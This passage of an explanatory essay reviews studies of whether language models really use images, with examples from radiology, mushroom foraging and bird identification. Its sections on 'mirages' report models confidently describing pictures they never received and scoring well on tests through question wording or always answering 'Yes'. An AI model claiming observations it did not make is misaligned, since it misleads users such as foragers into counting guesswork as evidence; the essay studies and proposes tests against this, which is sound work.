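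Tests of smell on newer models gave a similar result. Makri and Minsky (2026), in *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, asked 21 model configurations 1,010 questions about how strong, how pleasant and how alike various substances smell. The best configuration got 64.4 per cent right. On average, models scored about 7 percentage points higher when the question named the compound than when it gave a string of characters encoding the molecule's structure. Both identify the compound, but people who write about the smell of vanillin use its name and hardly ever its formula. Makri and Minsky reasonably conclude that the models' knowledge comes mainly from associations between words.

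In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had four models rate about 4,442 words that thousands of people had already rated. Some scales were abstract, such as how exciting a word is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through movements of each part of the body. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also trained on images. Xu and colleagues checked whether each model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another.

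| Type of scale | Comparisons | No sign that the model fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 28 | 16 |
| Sensory | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 20 | 2 |

GPT-4 had all six successes on the sensory and movement scales, and the two text-only models had none. GPT-4 also improved most over GPT-3.5 on scales closely connected with vision, which suggests that training on images helped. But Marjieh and colleagues had found no special improvement on colours. Settling the matter would require training the same model with and without images, which neither team could do.

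These ratings are only indirect evidence of whether a model can identify things. A person who says they experience roses strongly through smell has not described the smell, and a model could match every rating without having any information that distinguishes a rose from a lily. A model could also rate "mushroom" oddly and still reproduce a field guide's entry on gills.

*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also found that larger models come closer to people on such scales. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) instead had 21 models list the properties of abstract concepts, and found a large and consistent gap between the models and people. Because the concepts were abstract, the result is weak evidence about mushrooms, but it suggests that a model can score well on a rating scale and still differ greatly from people in what it would mention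 unprompted.

What a model learns from text can help once it receives pictures. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) reports that internal representations of text-only models partly line up with those of models trained on sensory data. According to *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), text-only training also makes it easier to teach a model to handle images later. Reading seems to give a model rough knowledge of how the visual world is organized, which it can use once an image encoder is added.

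### White gills in a book and in a photo

The training data of any large text-only model almost certainly includes the fact that the death cap, a deadly amanita mushroom, has white gills. That fact connects the species to the word "white". To recognise white gills in a photo, a model has to connect patches of light to that word, and no sentence about death caps explains how.

To judge the colour of a mushroom's gills from a photo, the model must first find them, and they may appear only as a thin strip beneath the cap. Then it must allow for the lighting, because the same gill produces different colour codes in sunshine and in shade. The photo has one code for each pixel, much like the codes Marjieh and colleagues typed in, but these record the light that reached the camera. Finally, the model has to decide where white ends and cream or very pale pink begins, which field guides can't settle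 without showing examples.

Even when the model has the right word, it has to reason from features to species, whereas the book describes the features of each species. Death caps have white gills, but so do many edible mushrooms, so a mushroom with white gills could be either. Dark brown gills would be strong evidence against a death cap. Reading helps with this reasoning because it can teach a model which species share a feature and which combinations matter. A text-only model might therefore do well if someone else looked and supplied the right words. Researchers have tested this in radiology, where experts routinely write down what they see.

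### A radiologist's words in place of the scan

*Incremental Diagnostic Value of Clinical Information for Large Language Models* divides radiology reporting into two steps. The radiologist first identifies the findings, which are the abnormalities visible in the images, and then combines them with the patient's history to reach a conclusion. A model that is given the written findings doesn't have to identify them in the images.

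Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2024), in *ChatGPT’s diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information*, compared diagnosis from text with diagnosis from images on 106 quiz cases from the journal *Skeletal Radiology*. GPT-4 received the patient's history and the written findings. GPT-4V, the version that accepted images, received the history and the images. Two radiologists also diagnosed every case from the history and images.

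| Who made the diagnosis | What they had besides the history | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Written findings | 43% |
| GPT-4V | Images | 8% |
| Radiology resident | Images | 41% |
| Board-certified radiologist | Images | 53% |

The resident had to find the abnormalities and GPT-4 did not, so the comparison doesn't show that GPT-4 was as good as a resident. Horiuchi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the findings from the "Answer" section of each quiz, whose writer already knew the diagnosis. They removed the diagnosis, the biopsy results and the discussion, but the findings still reflected the writer's judgement about what was worth mentioning. A scan contains countless shadows and edges, most of them normal, and an expert who describes the border of a bone lesion has already picked it out from everything else and classified it. The 35-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4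 shows roughly how much this work helped a model that could do hardly any of it.

The tests date from autumn 2023, and the 8 per cent figure is now out of date. Models still differ in how much they benefit from images. In *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, adding the images to exam questions gave GPT-5.1 no significant benefit and Claude models a modest one, while Gemini 3 Pro made good use of them. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered around 90 per cent of exam questions on CT, ultrasound and X-rays.

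The gap remains on harder cases. In *Medical thinking with multiple images*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a test from 720 published teaching cases, each with about eight images and five diagnoses to choose from. They discarded cases that a set of text-only models could all solve. Claude-4.6-Opus got 57.2 per cent right, Gemini-3-Pro 55.3 and GPT-5.2 54.9. Accuracy rose when the researchers gave models experts' written findings and summaries of the images, but those the models wrote themselves helped little or lowered accuracy.

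The improvement may overstate what the models lack, because the summaries come from teaching cases, and their writers, like the writers of the quiz answers, generally know how the case turned out. But the contrast between the expert's summary and the model's own is hard to explain unless the models missed or misread things in the images. An audit of the models' working also supports this explanation, since about three quarters of the 44 steps with errors involved misunderstanding an image. The rest involved faulty reasoning.

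Describing a picture in words sometimes helps a model that has read it correctly. *DISSECT* (Kukreja, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 vision-language models on school questions about chemistry and biology diagrams. In one condition, each model first described the diagram, then answered from its own description without the picture. All 15 open-source models did better this way, by an average of 7.8 points in chemistry and 5.7 in biology. They had evidently extracted the information from the diagram but failed to use it when answering directly. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than a point.

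The two results are compatible, because textbook diagrams, unlike scans, are drawn to be easy to read. They also suggest a way to test whether a model can be trusted with a particular kind of picture, by asking it the same questions with the raw picture, with its own description and with an expert's description. If only the expert's description produces good answers, the model has trouble perceiving the picture. If the model's own description works as well as the expert's, the model can see well enough and may just need to describe the picture before answering. If even the expert's description fails, the model lacks the knowledge or the reasoning.

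An image may add almost nothing once a model has an expert's description of it. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026) tested models that explain medical images in everyday language. Supplying an expert's caption improved the explanations. Removing the image but keeping the caption then lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's score by 0.2 points and raised GPT-5.4-mini's by 1.2. The model is rewording a radiologist's description, which a developer could mistake for understanding the scan.

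A model's accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the description it is given. In *GPT-4 vs. radiologists*, GPT-4 identified tumours in the middle of the chest from written reports with 73.3 per cent accuracy overall, but only 60.8 per cent on reports that two chest radiologists had graded as low quality. Even these low-quality reports were written by radiologists. Radiology residents scored 22.0 per cent on them, so GPT-4 handled poor descriptions better than junior doctors did, but it could not recover what the writer had left out.

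### When a layperson writes the description

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the person describing the problem has no training. Doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone with symptoms at home, each with more detail than a diagnosis required. The researchers assigned 1,298 people in the UK to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use their usual sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted website. Participants then named the conditions they thought relevant and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

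The models named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time when the researchers gave them the full written scenarios. People using the same models did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, which was worse than the people without a chatbot. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69 per cent of these conversations, about 26 points below their rate with the full scenarios. The remaining drop of about 34 points occurred because participants did not pick out or pass on the right suggestion, which has more to do with how people use answers than with how they describe problems.

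Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the first message contained only part of the information needed, and in 7 of those the user added more symptoms later, either unprompted or in response to a question. Some users asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's answers. Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room.

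A doctor had already put the scenario into plain English for these participants, so they didn't have to notice that a neck was stiff or decide whether a rash was raised, and they still left things out. People describing their own bodies, or a mushroom, have to notice things as well as report them, so they will probably leave out more, although they can look again in a way that someone reading a scenario can't. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A developer who wants to know should test with real people. When Bean and colleagues had a model play the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than the humans, and its results did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

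### What the forager leaves out

The forager told the chatbot that the mushroom had a white cap, white gills and a stem about as long as a finger. A mycologist would want to know several other things. We lack good evidence on how beginners describe mushrooms, so we have to infer what they probably leave out from the medical results and from what it takes to notice each feature.

| Feature | What a beginner might write | What the chatbot can't tell |
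|---|---|---|
| Base of the stem | Nothing, because the stem was cut and the base is still in the soil | Whether there was a cup, a warning sign of an amanita |
| Ring on the stem | "No ring" | Whether it never had one or the ring has fallen off |
| Gill colour | "White" | Whether an expert would say white, cream or pale pink |
| Spore colour | Nothing, because seeing it means leaving the cap on paper for hours | Whether the spores are white, like an amanita's, or dark brown, like a field mushroom's |
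| Smell | "Mushroomy" | Almost anything about the smell |
| Surroundings | "In the woods" | Which trees grow nearby |

The forager did not mention finding the mushroom under oaks, presumably not realising that the trees could matter. Death caps often grow with oaks.

A model can ask about details that a description leaves out, and its reading helps it know what to ask. It can ask about each feature that separates the death cap from its look-alikes. The questions need to allow for "I can't tell". A forager who has cut the stem and is asked whether the mushroom has a cup at its base may well answer no because no cup is visible. The chatbot would then treat a missing observation as evidence of safety.

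Misnaming, such as calling faintly pink gills white, is harder to deal with. More questions may not help, because the forager answers them all with the same untrained eye. The chatbot can ask for a comparison instead, for example by having the forager hold the gills against white paper in daylight and say whether the colours match. Beginners can probably do that more reliably than name a colour, though this would need testing.

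If the model can read images, a photo avoids the problem of naming colours, but it doesn't show the base, which was left in the ground. The forager's typed description fits a death cap as well as it fits several edible species, so it can't support a verdict that the mushroom is safe to eat, however much the model has read.

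## Testing whether an answer depends on the image

Even with a clear photo of the gills, the chatbot might give the same reply it would have given to the typed message alone. A high score on picture questions doesn't rule this out, because the wording of a question often gives away much of the answer. To find out whether the picture made a difference, a tester has to change it and see whether the answer changes.

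### Taking the picture away

The simplest test is to leave the picture out. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, covering 20 subjects from X-rays to number plates, and sent them to models with no picture attached. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, should have pointed out that the picture was missing, but on average they confidently described a picture more than 60 per cent of the time. Asked which bird the photograph showed, Gemini 3 Pro named a red-shouldered hawk and cited the rusty-red bars on its chest.

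Asadi and colleagues use the term "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image it never received. The model makes up the image and then reasons from it, whereas in an ordinary hallucination it adds a false detail to an image it does have. The final answer may still be right, which makes mirages hard to catch by checking answers.

How often mirages occur depends on the prompt. An instruction to rely on the visual evidence, which is common in tests of this kind, raised the mirage rate to between 90 and 100 per cent for most of the models. Consumer chat apps produced fewer mirages than the interfaces developers use, but that advantage disappeared when the message included a line saying it had one attachment. A failed upload could plausibly produce such a message.

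The invented answers are also skewed. Asked 200 times about each of five kinds of missing medical image, Gemini 3 Pro often diagnosed heart attacks, melanomas and other cancers. A bias towards edible species would be much worse for a forager than a bias towards poisonous ones, and the medical results don't show which to expect.

To measure how much of a test score survives without pictures, Asadi and colleagues define a mirage score:

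mirage score = (accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images) × 100%

GPT-5.1, for example, got 61.5 per cent on a test about microscope images. Without the images, it answered 456 of the 1,042 questions correctly, or 43.8 per cent. Its mirage score, the percentage of its accuracy that it kept without the images, was therefore about 71. Across six well-known tests, four models kept on average 70 to 80 per cent of their accuracy without the images, with medical tests at the upper end.

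The score needs careful interpretation because guessing alone earns marks. On yes-or-no questions, which make up one of the six tests, random guessing gets half right, so a model with 80 per cent accuracy would have a mirage score of about 62 even if the wording gave nothing away. The figures also seem to vary between runs. Asadi and colleagues state that, for every model and test, the accuracy without images was larger than the amount the images added, which implies scores above 50. Yet the counts they give later for Gemini 3 Pro on the microscopy test give a score of only 47. The general finding doesn't depend on that one number, but "70 to 80 per cent" is best read as a rough range.

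Their most striking result came from a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards. They trained it on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from ReXVQA, a set of questions about chest X-rays, with all the X-rays removed. On questions it had not seen before, it beat every frontier model and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that were sometimes indistinguishable from the reference ones. The comparison with radiologists was hardly fair, because they had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. But the result does mean that beating radiologists on this test is not evidence that a model can read an X-ray.

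Test designers often try to remove questions that can be answered without the picture by telling a model that the picture is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 scored lower when told to guess than when the picture was left out without notice, so this check misses some of those questions. Asadi and colleagues prefer to drop every question that any of the models being compared answered correctly without the picture. This left about a quarter of the questions in three tests, and GPT-5.1's microscopy score fell from 61.5 to 15.4 per cent.

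That fall exaggerates the problem. The procedure keeps only questions that GPT-5.1 had already answered wrongly, so the model would score zero by repeating its earlier answers and about 20 per cent by guessing at random among five options. The shortened test is useful for ranking the models, the only use its designers claim for it.

### Swapping the picture

Another weakness of removing the picture is that the result depends on a model's default answer when it has no usable image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, replaced X-rays with random noise or a photo of a cat. Three models that other tests showed to be using the X-rays then said "No" every time they answered a question about whether a finding was present. Their accuracy therefore equalled the share of questions whose correct answer was "No",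 and would have changed on a test with a different mix of correct answers.

Lotfinia and colleagues therefore rely mainly on a swap test, which keeps the question and replaces the X-ray with a real one from another patient.

1. Ask whether a finding, such as pneumonia, is present in the original X-ray. Keep only the cases the model gets right.
2. Ask again with another patient's X-ray that has the same label, so that the right answer stays the same. The share of answers that do not change is the unrelated-image answer rate (UAR).
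3. Ask again with an X-ray that has the opposite label, so that the right answer is now the other one. The share of answers that change is the opposite-label flip rate (OFR).
4. Subtract the changes that should not have happened from the changes that should. The result is the swap specificity premium (SSP), so SSP = OFR − (100 − UAR).

Qwen3-VL-32B, a general-purpose model that anyone can download, answered 1,150 of the original questions correctly. Under the same-label swap it changed 25.7 per cent of those answers, even though the correct answer was still the same. Under the opposite-label swap it changed 48.4 per cent, so its premium is 22.7 points. The picture clearly affects its answers, but it kept more than half of its originally correct answers when the new X-ray made them wrong.

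| System | Kept under same-label swap (UAR) | Changed under opposite-label swap (OFR) | Premium (SSP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal reader | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| RAD-DINO (image-only classifier) | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100 | 0 | 0 |

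Gemma's premium covers only the questions it answered under both swaps, so it is slightly lower than the other two columns imply.

Mistral-Small-4-119B shows why the test needs both swaps. It changed 15.0 per cent of its answers when the new image had a different label and 13.6 per cent when the label stayed the same. The first figure alone would suggest weak use of the picture, but the difference between the two is too small to distinguish from zero. The model's answers shift a little whenever the picture changes, but not in a useful direction. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered "Yes" to every input. A simple specialist classifier that does not take the question as input had the best premium, although its training images included some of the X-rays in the test.

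Even an excellent radiologist would not reach 100, because the labels come from software that makes mistakes when reading the original reports. The replacement X-rays are also chosen only by whether they match the original on one finding. A patient with a collapsed lung may have a tube in the chest, and a model that detected the tube would change its answer as reliably as one that detected the collapse. So a high premium shows that the model's answers depend on the image, but it doesn't identify which part of the image they depend on.

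Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as the evidence. This changed between 17.5 and 33.5 per cent of the correct answers of the three vision-language models that use the image. The answers that didn't change may still have come from the image, because signs of disease often extend beyond the marked box. When two radiologists read X-rays with the same kind of mask, they also kept most of their correct answers, with one changing 38.4 per cent and the other only 13.3 per cent. The swaps are therefore the better test of whether a model uses the image at all.

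An average premium can hide large differences between findings. The systems that used the image changed 67 to 92 per cent of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) when the label changed. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, three of the four changed less than 6 per cent. Tests of mushroom identifiers should likewise report results for each pair of look-alikes separately, because a model could respond well to a bright red cap and not at all to a ring on the stem.

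A model's stated confidence cannot replace the test. Qwen3-VL-32B's stated confidence averaged 93.5 per cent for correct answers that stayed the same when the marked evidence was blacked out, and 82.3 per cent for correct answers that changed. The other image-using systems showed the same pattern. Releasing only the most confident answers would therefore favour those that depended less on the marked evidence.

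### Full marks for always saying yes

Lotfinia and colleagues also gave the questions to MedGemma-27B-text, a medical model, without any images. On 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8 per cent, 4.5 points above Gemma-4-26B, which had the X-rays. The text-only model answers "Yes" to nearly every such question, and a program that always answered "Yes" would have scored 100 per cent.

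This shows up in balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity (the share of cases with the finding that a model gets right) and specificity (the share of cases without it that the model gets right). A program that always answers "Yes" has a sensitivity of 100 per cent and a specificity of 0, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent. Over 1,852 questions that included both kinds of case, the text-only model's balanced accuracy was 49.4 per cent. A score near 50 was almost inevitable, because the model received the same words whether or not the finding was present.

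On the questions that needed the X-ray, Gemma-4-26B beat the text-only model by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy. The image helped, but the gain is modest for a task that depends on reading the X-ray.

Two radiologists read a set of 200 cases, half with the finding and half without, and got 86.0 and 82.0 per cent right. The systems got between 50.0 and 73.0 per cent right. Those that used the image detected findings about as well as the radiologists, but also answered "Yes" to between 40 and 49 per cent of the cases without the finding. On a separate set of 80 cases, all with the finding, LLaVA-Med-7B answered "Yes" every time and so scored 100 per cent, while three radiologists scored between 58.8 and 81.3 per cent.

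The comparison somewhat favored the radiologists, because the models received smaller copies of the X-rays. All eight models were also open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so the figures can't be applied to the leading closed models. The swap test can still be run on closed models, because it needs only a model's answers and a set of labelled images.

The equivalent mistake with mushrooms would be to test a chatbot only on poisonous species. A chatbot that called everything poisonous would get a perfect score, but foragers would soon learn to ignore it. A proper test also needs edible look-alikes, in numbers that make giving the same answer every time score no better than chance.

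### When context is legitimate

One objection to these tests is that experts don't judge from the image alone. A radiologist reads the patient's history before the scan, and a mycologist asks what month it is and which trees are nearby. So a model that answers correctly because it knows which diseases are common may be diagnosing well.

The objection is right about context, and it affects how to read a swap test. Suppose a patient's history makes pneumonia nine times as likely as not, and the X-ray has an appearance three times as common in people without pneumonia as in people with it. Pneumonia is then three times as likely as not, so it is still the better answer. A good doctor would keep that answer but lower their confidence from 90 to 75 per cent. In a swap test, the unchanged answer would count as a failure to respond to the picture. When the question includes a history, testers should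 therefore check whether the stated probability changes, as well as whether the answer does.

The X-ray questions that Lotfinia and colleagues used, however, named only a finding and gave no patient history. A model therefore made an error if it kept its answer when the image was swapped for one with the opposite label.

Asadi and colleagues reply that a model should decline and ask for the picture when it is missing, and that the tests were supposed to measure sight. Both points are fair, but the model's false claim to have seen something seems to matter more. A chatbot may reasonably tell a forager that white mushrooms under oaks in autumn are sometimes death caps. If it also claims to see a ring that it has not detected, the forager will count the same background knowledge twice, once as knowledge and once as observation. The claimed observation adds no evidence, even if it is correct,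 because it rests on the same assumptions.

### Detecting mirages and training models to decline

One remedy is to check whether the picture fits the question before releasing an answer. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector built around CLIP, a separate model that scores how well a picture matches a piece of text. The detector compares the question with small patches of the picture at successive stages of CLIP's processing, because the match tends to strengthen at later stages when the picture is relevant. The full version also checks for blank images and asks the vision-language model itself whether the picture is suitable.

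Fourteen models were tested on 19,004 combinations of question and picture. A quarter had the right picture, a quarter a wrong one from the same field, a quarter a wrong one from another field, and a quarter a black rectangle. Without the detector, mirages made up 57.3 to 75.0 per cent of all cases, and 75 per cent was the maximum because only three quarters of the cases had an unsuitable picture. GPT-5.4 reached 72.6 per cent and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 57.3, so newer models than those in *Mirage* had the problem too. These baseline figures are probably too high, because the automatic judge looked only for signs of uncertainty and could count an accurate description of the wrong picture as a mirage.

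With the full detector, the rate fell to between 5.9 and 7.2 per cent. Requiring the model to classify the picture before answering lowered Claude Opus 4.8's rate to 11.5 per cent, a large improvement for a change of prompt, but it did little for some weaker models.

The detector is less reliable when the wrong picture looks much like the right one. For mismatched chest X-rays in one test set, the CLIP measure did no better than chance. Miah and colleagues also stress that the detector measures relevance, not correctness. It could stop a chatbot from identifying a mushroom from a photo of a car park, but it would pass a photo of the forager's own mushroom taken from above, even though the base and ring are out of sight.

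The other remedy is to train models to decline. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, first explain why ordinary training does so little to prevent mirages. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the right answer. The most that a model can gain by using the image is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

where H(A | Q) is the uncertainty about the answer A given only the question Q, and H(A | Q, V) is the uncertainty that remains once the image V is known too. If "Yes" is the answer to 95 per cent of questions worded a certain way, the uncertainty from the question alone is only about 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for an even split. Even perfect eyesight can't earn more than that. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched pictures, so nothing in training determines how a model should respond to one.

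Ahmed and colleagues therefore taught models to match questions with their pictures, then trained them on each question four times, with the right picture, a blank one, a wrong one from the same field and a wrong one from another field. They trained the models to decline to answer in the last three cases. Across 15 training runs on ten open models, the share of unsuitable pictures that led to a mirage fell from 45.0–88.2 per cent to 2.9–18.1 per cent.

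As a side effect, the models sometimes declined to answer when the picture was valid. In four runs of the same model with different random starting points, this happened with between 3.5 and 25.0 per cent of valid pictures, and the runs with the fewest mirages declined most often. A developer would have to measure this rate for each trained copy instead of relying on the method's average. Wrong pictures from the same field were again the hardest, producing mirages 24.4 per cent of the time on average in those four runs, compared with 0.4 per cent for blank pictures.

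Training a chatbot on labelled photos could raise its mirage rate. When Ahmed and colleagues trained one model only on questions with their correct pictures, the rate rose from 44.7 to 96.4 per cent. It was still 77.3 per cent when the training also included questions that no picture could answer, with refusals as the target. The model needed examples in which the same question became unanswerable because of the picture. A chatbot meant to decline to answer when the base of a mushroom's stem is hidden therefore probably needs training photos with hidden bases, though the study did not test this kind of missing feature.

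How mirages arise inside a model may also matter. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models and could partly tell mirage-like answers from others, even when a picture was present. They hypothesize that some mirages come straight from patterns in the text, while in others the model forms something like a false image internally. If so, rewriting test questions to remove giveaway wording would help only with the first kind. They counted an answer as mirage-like if it was nearly the same with and without the picture, but a model could give the same answer both times and still have used the picture when it was present.

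### Mistakes that remain when a model does use the picture

A model can pass a swap test and still misread the image. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 current models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98 per cent of the time on a single try. About 73 per cent of the wrong answers from all 18 models were errors of visual perception, or 72 per cent according to a second automatic judge. The most common of these were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting. Models also repeatedly had difficulty with partly hidden objects, which is discouraging for identifying anything that grows in grass or leaf litter.

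Longer reasoning did little to reduce these errors. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted a set as passed only if a model answered all four correctly on every one of four tries. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its score fell from 97.5 to 55.1 per cent on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9 to 66.8 per cent on vision questions. This makes sense if reasoning works mostly on what the model has already extracted from the picture.

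*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about scenes, attributed 53 per cent of 8,573 failures to perception and only 5 per cent to abstract reasoning. Most of the rest involved inferring something that the picture did not show directly. The share of perceptual errors applies to this test and not to everything people ask, because more than half of the questions came with pictures and the designers kept only questions that at least one model had failed. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 61.8 per cent of the counting questions were not solved by any of eight models in any of three attempts, although that was before its designers added the stronger GPT-6 Astra.

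Models do at least as well as people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), people correctly answered 71.3 per cent of questions about distance thresholds, such as how many objects are near another one, while GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6 per cent. The people and the models answered different selections of questions, so the gap is approximate. None of these four tests required a mycologist's or a radiologist's training, and how well a model counts mugs is only weak evidence about whether it can tell cream gills from white.

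If a mushroom-identification model keeps overlooking rings, a close-up of the stem will probably help it more than extra time to reason. The developer can check by swapping close-ups of ringed and ringless stems, keeping the forager's question the same, to see whether the answer changes.

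## Identifying birds from photographs and sound

Bird identification should suit a model well, because volunteers have named the birds in millions of photographs and recordings, field guides describe nearly every species, and a wrong name seldom hurts anyone. But some species look alike and differ mainly in their songs, so even a sharp photo may not be enough to tell them apart.

### Jizz

Birders use the word "jizz" for the overall impression by which they recognise a species. Ellis (2011), in *Jizz and the Joy of Pattern Recognition*, quotes the naturalist Coward's 1922 description of a man who sees a bird too far away to make out its form, colour or pattern, yet knows at once that it is a lark. Asked how he knows, the man mentions its shape, size or manner of flight, but Coward insists there is something more, "definite, yet indefinable".

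Between 2003 and 2005, Ellis went into the field with British naturalists, mostly people who study mosses and plants. One expert taught beginners to tell two bog mosses apart by checking whether a tiny leaf was symmetrical. She recognized them by their jizz, or overall impression, which she thought would be hard to convey. A botanist had come to trust jizz by comparing it with features that anyone can check, such as curly hairs under a leaf. He or she still went back to those features when challenged. Hamilton's *On Jizz and Bird Worlds* describes the same habit among birders, who go through the field marks one by one when the overall impression isn't enough.

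So jizz seems to be a practised skill that often relies on cues people have written down, much as Horsey's account of chick sexing would predict. It can also mislead. According to Ellis, many of the misidentifications that reach Britain's Biological Records Centre come from experts, who can sometimes skip the usual check of individual features because of their reputation. Ellis gives no error rates, and experts may make many of the errors because they send in more records. Still, a model that refers a user to an expert could sensibly suggest asking which features settle the identification.

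Part of a bird's jizz is how it moves. One naturalist told Ellis that he recognised one bird because it flew like a sack of potatoes. A still photo doesn't show movement, so a birder who is excellent in the field may be less accurate with a user's snapshot.

### Birders' mistakes by ear

Birders in woodland often hear birds they never see. Many surveys rely on point counts, in which an observer stands in one place and lists every bird seen or heard. Farmer, Leonard and Horn (2012), in *Observer Effects and Avian-Call-Count Survey Quality*, simulated such counts online, using pairs of similar-sounding species, one rare and one common. Self-described experts missed common species with a probability of 0.11, while moderately skilled observers missed rare ones with a probability of 0.54.

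Farmer and colleagues found that more skilled observers were more confident, but overconfidence was high at every level of skill. Measured as a proportion, it averaged 0.73. They advise against judging records by the observer's confidence. Poor feedback is one likely cause of the overconfidence, because a birder who misnames a hidden bird may never see it and learn of the mistake.

Farmer (2012), in *Observer error in citizen ornithology*, found that experts were more likely to falsely report rare species, while moderately skilled observers were more likely to falsely report common ones. An expert knows the rare species exists and how it sounds, which presumably makes it easier to hear one by mistake. An expert's word is therefore least reliable for a surprising record, when a user has most reason to ask for it. A recording that others can replay is better evidence.

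### Photos that experts could not settle

Most tests of bird identification use only photos that people have already identified, so a model never needs to decline to answer. *RealBirdID* (Lawrence, Chasmai and colleagues, 2026) adds photos for which the right answer is that the species can't be determined. These photos come from iNaturalist, a website where volunteers post pictures of wildlife and identify one another's finds.

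Lawrence and colleagues used software to discard very poor pictures and those with no visible bird from a set of 1.4 million bird observations. They searched the remaining 410,000 for birds that volunteers had identified only to genus, with comments explaining why. An expert checked some of the results, and the team used those checks to improve the search. This produced 3,253 unanswerable photos, each labelled with a reason, such as a blocked view, a bad angle, poor image quality or the need to hear the bird. For comparison, the team collected 31,885 identifiable photos of 3,442 species from the same genera.

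The models got the same question about every photo, "What is the species of this bird?", so the wording gave no hint about whether to answer. The table shows top-1 accuracy, the share of first answers that were correct. BioCLIP is a specialist model that matches pictures of living things to their names, and the others are vision-language models.

| Model | Species, answerable photos | Genus, answerable photos | Genus, unanswerable photos |
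|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10.4% | 45.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12.7% | 52.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.7% | 40.6% | 52.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.5% | 16.7% | 34.7% |
| BioCLIP | 17.0% | 57.0% | 57.6% |

Random guessing among 3,442 species would be right about 0.03 per cent of the time, so even the weakest model had learned something. The test is also harder than ordinary use, and GPT-5 would surely have named more than a tenth of the birds in people's gardens. The test includes every species in a genus for which the team could find good photos, so obscure birds make up a far larger share of it than of the pictures users send. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also ran with minimal reasoning, without tools and without being told where the photo was taken.

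A newer specialist model, BioCLIP-2, named 41 per cent of the species and 76 per cent of the genera. About 57 per cent of the answerable photos also appear in its training data, so these scores are probably too high.

All five models in the table named the genus more often for the unanswerable photos than for the answerable ones. This is probably because most of the unanswerable photos show birds from a few familiar groups. Crows and ravens are the most common, followed by large white-headed gulls, kingbirds and a group of small flycatchers called *Empidonax*. Recognizing a bird as some kind of crow is much easier than telling which kind it is. GPT-5 would have been right more often than not on these photos if it had named only the genus.

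### What a range map adds

A birder in Ohio doesn't consider species that live only in New Guinea. Lawrence and colleagues gave the models a similar advantage by limiting their choices to the species that a program estimated, from coordinates, to occur in a place. The models' average score rose from 57.2 to 88.1 out of 100, on a scale that gives more credit for more specific correct answers.

Much of that gain arose because the shortlists almost always contained only species from the correct genus, so the models could hardly get the genus wrong. A real list of the birds around a user's home would include many genera and help less, though still a good deal. A chatbot can get the same information by asking where and when the user took the photo.

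Filtering by location can also rule out the right species. BirdNET, a program that identifies birds by sound, can use a local species list. In *A global assessment of BirdNET performance* (Funosas, Sebastián-González and colleagues, 2026), one Asian warbler, *Abroscopus albogularis*, was audible in 969 recordings, but the automatic lists included it for only 111 of them, and BirdNET never reported it. Such lists rely on birdwatchers' past records, so they are least reliable where few people watch birds.

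### Declining, and giving the wrong reason

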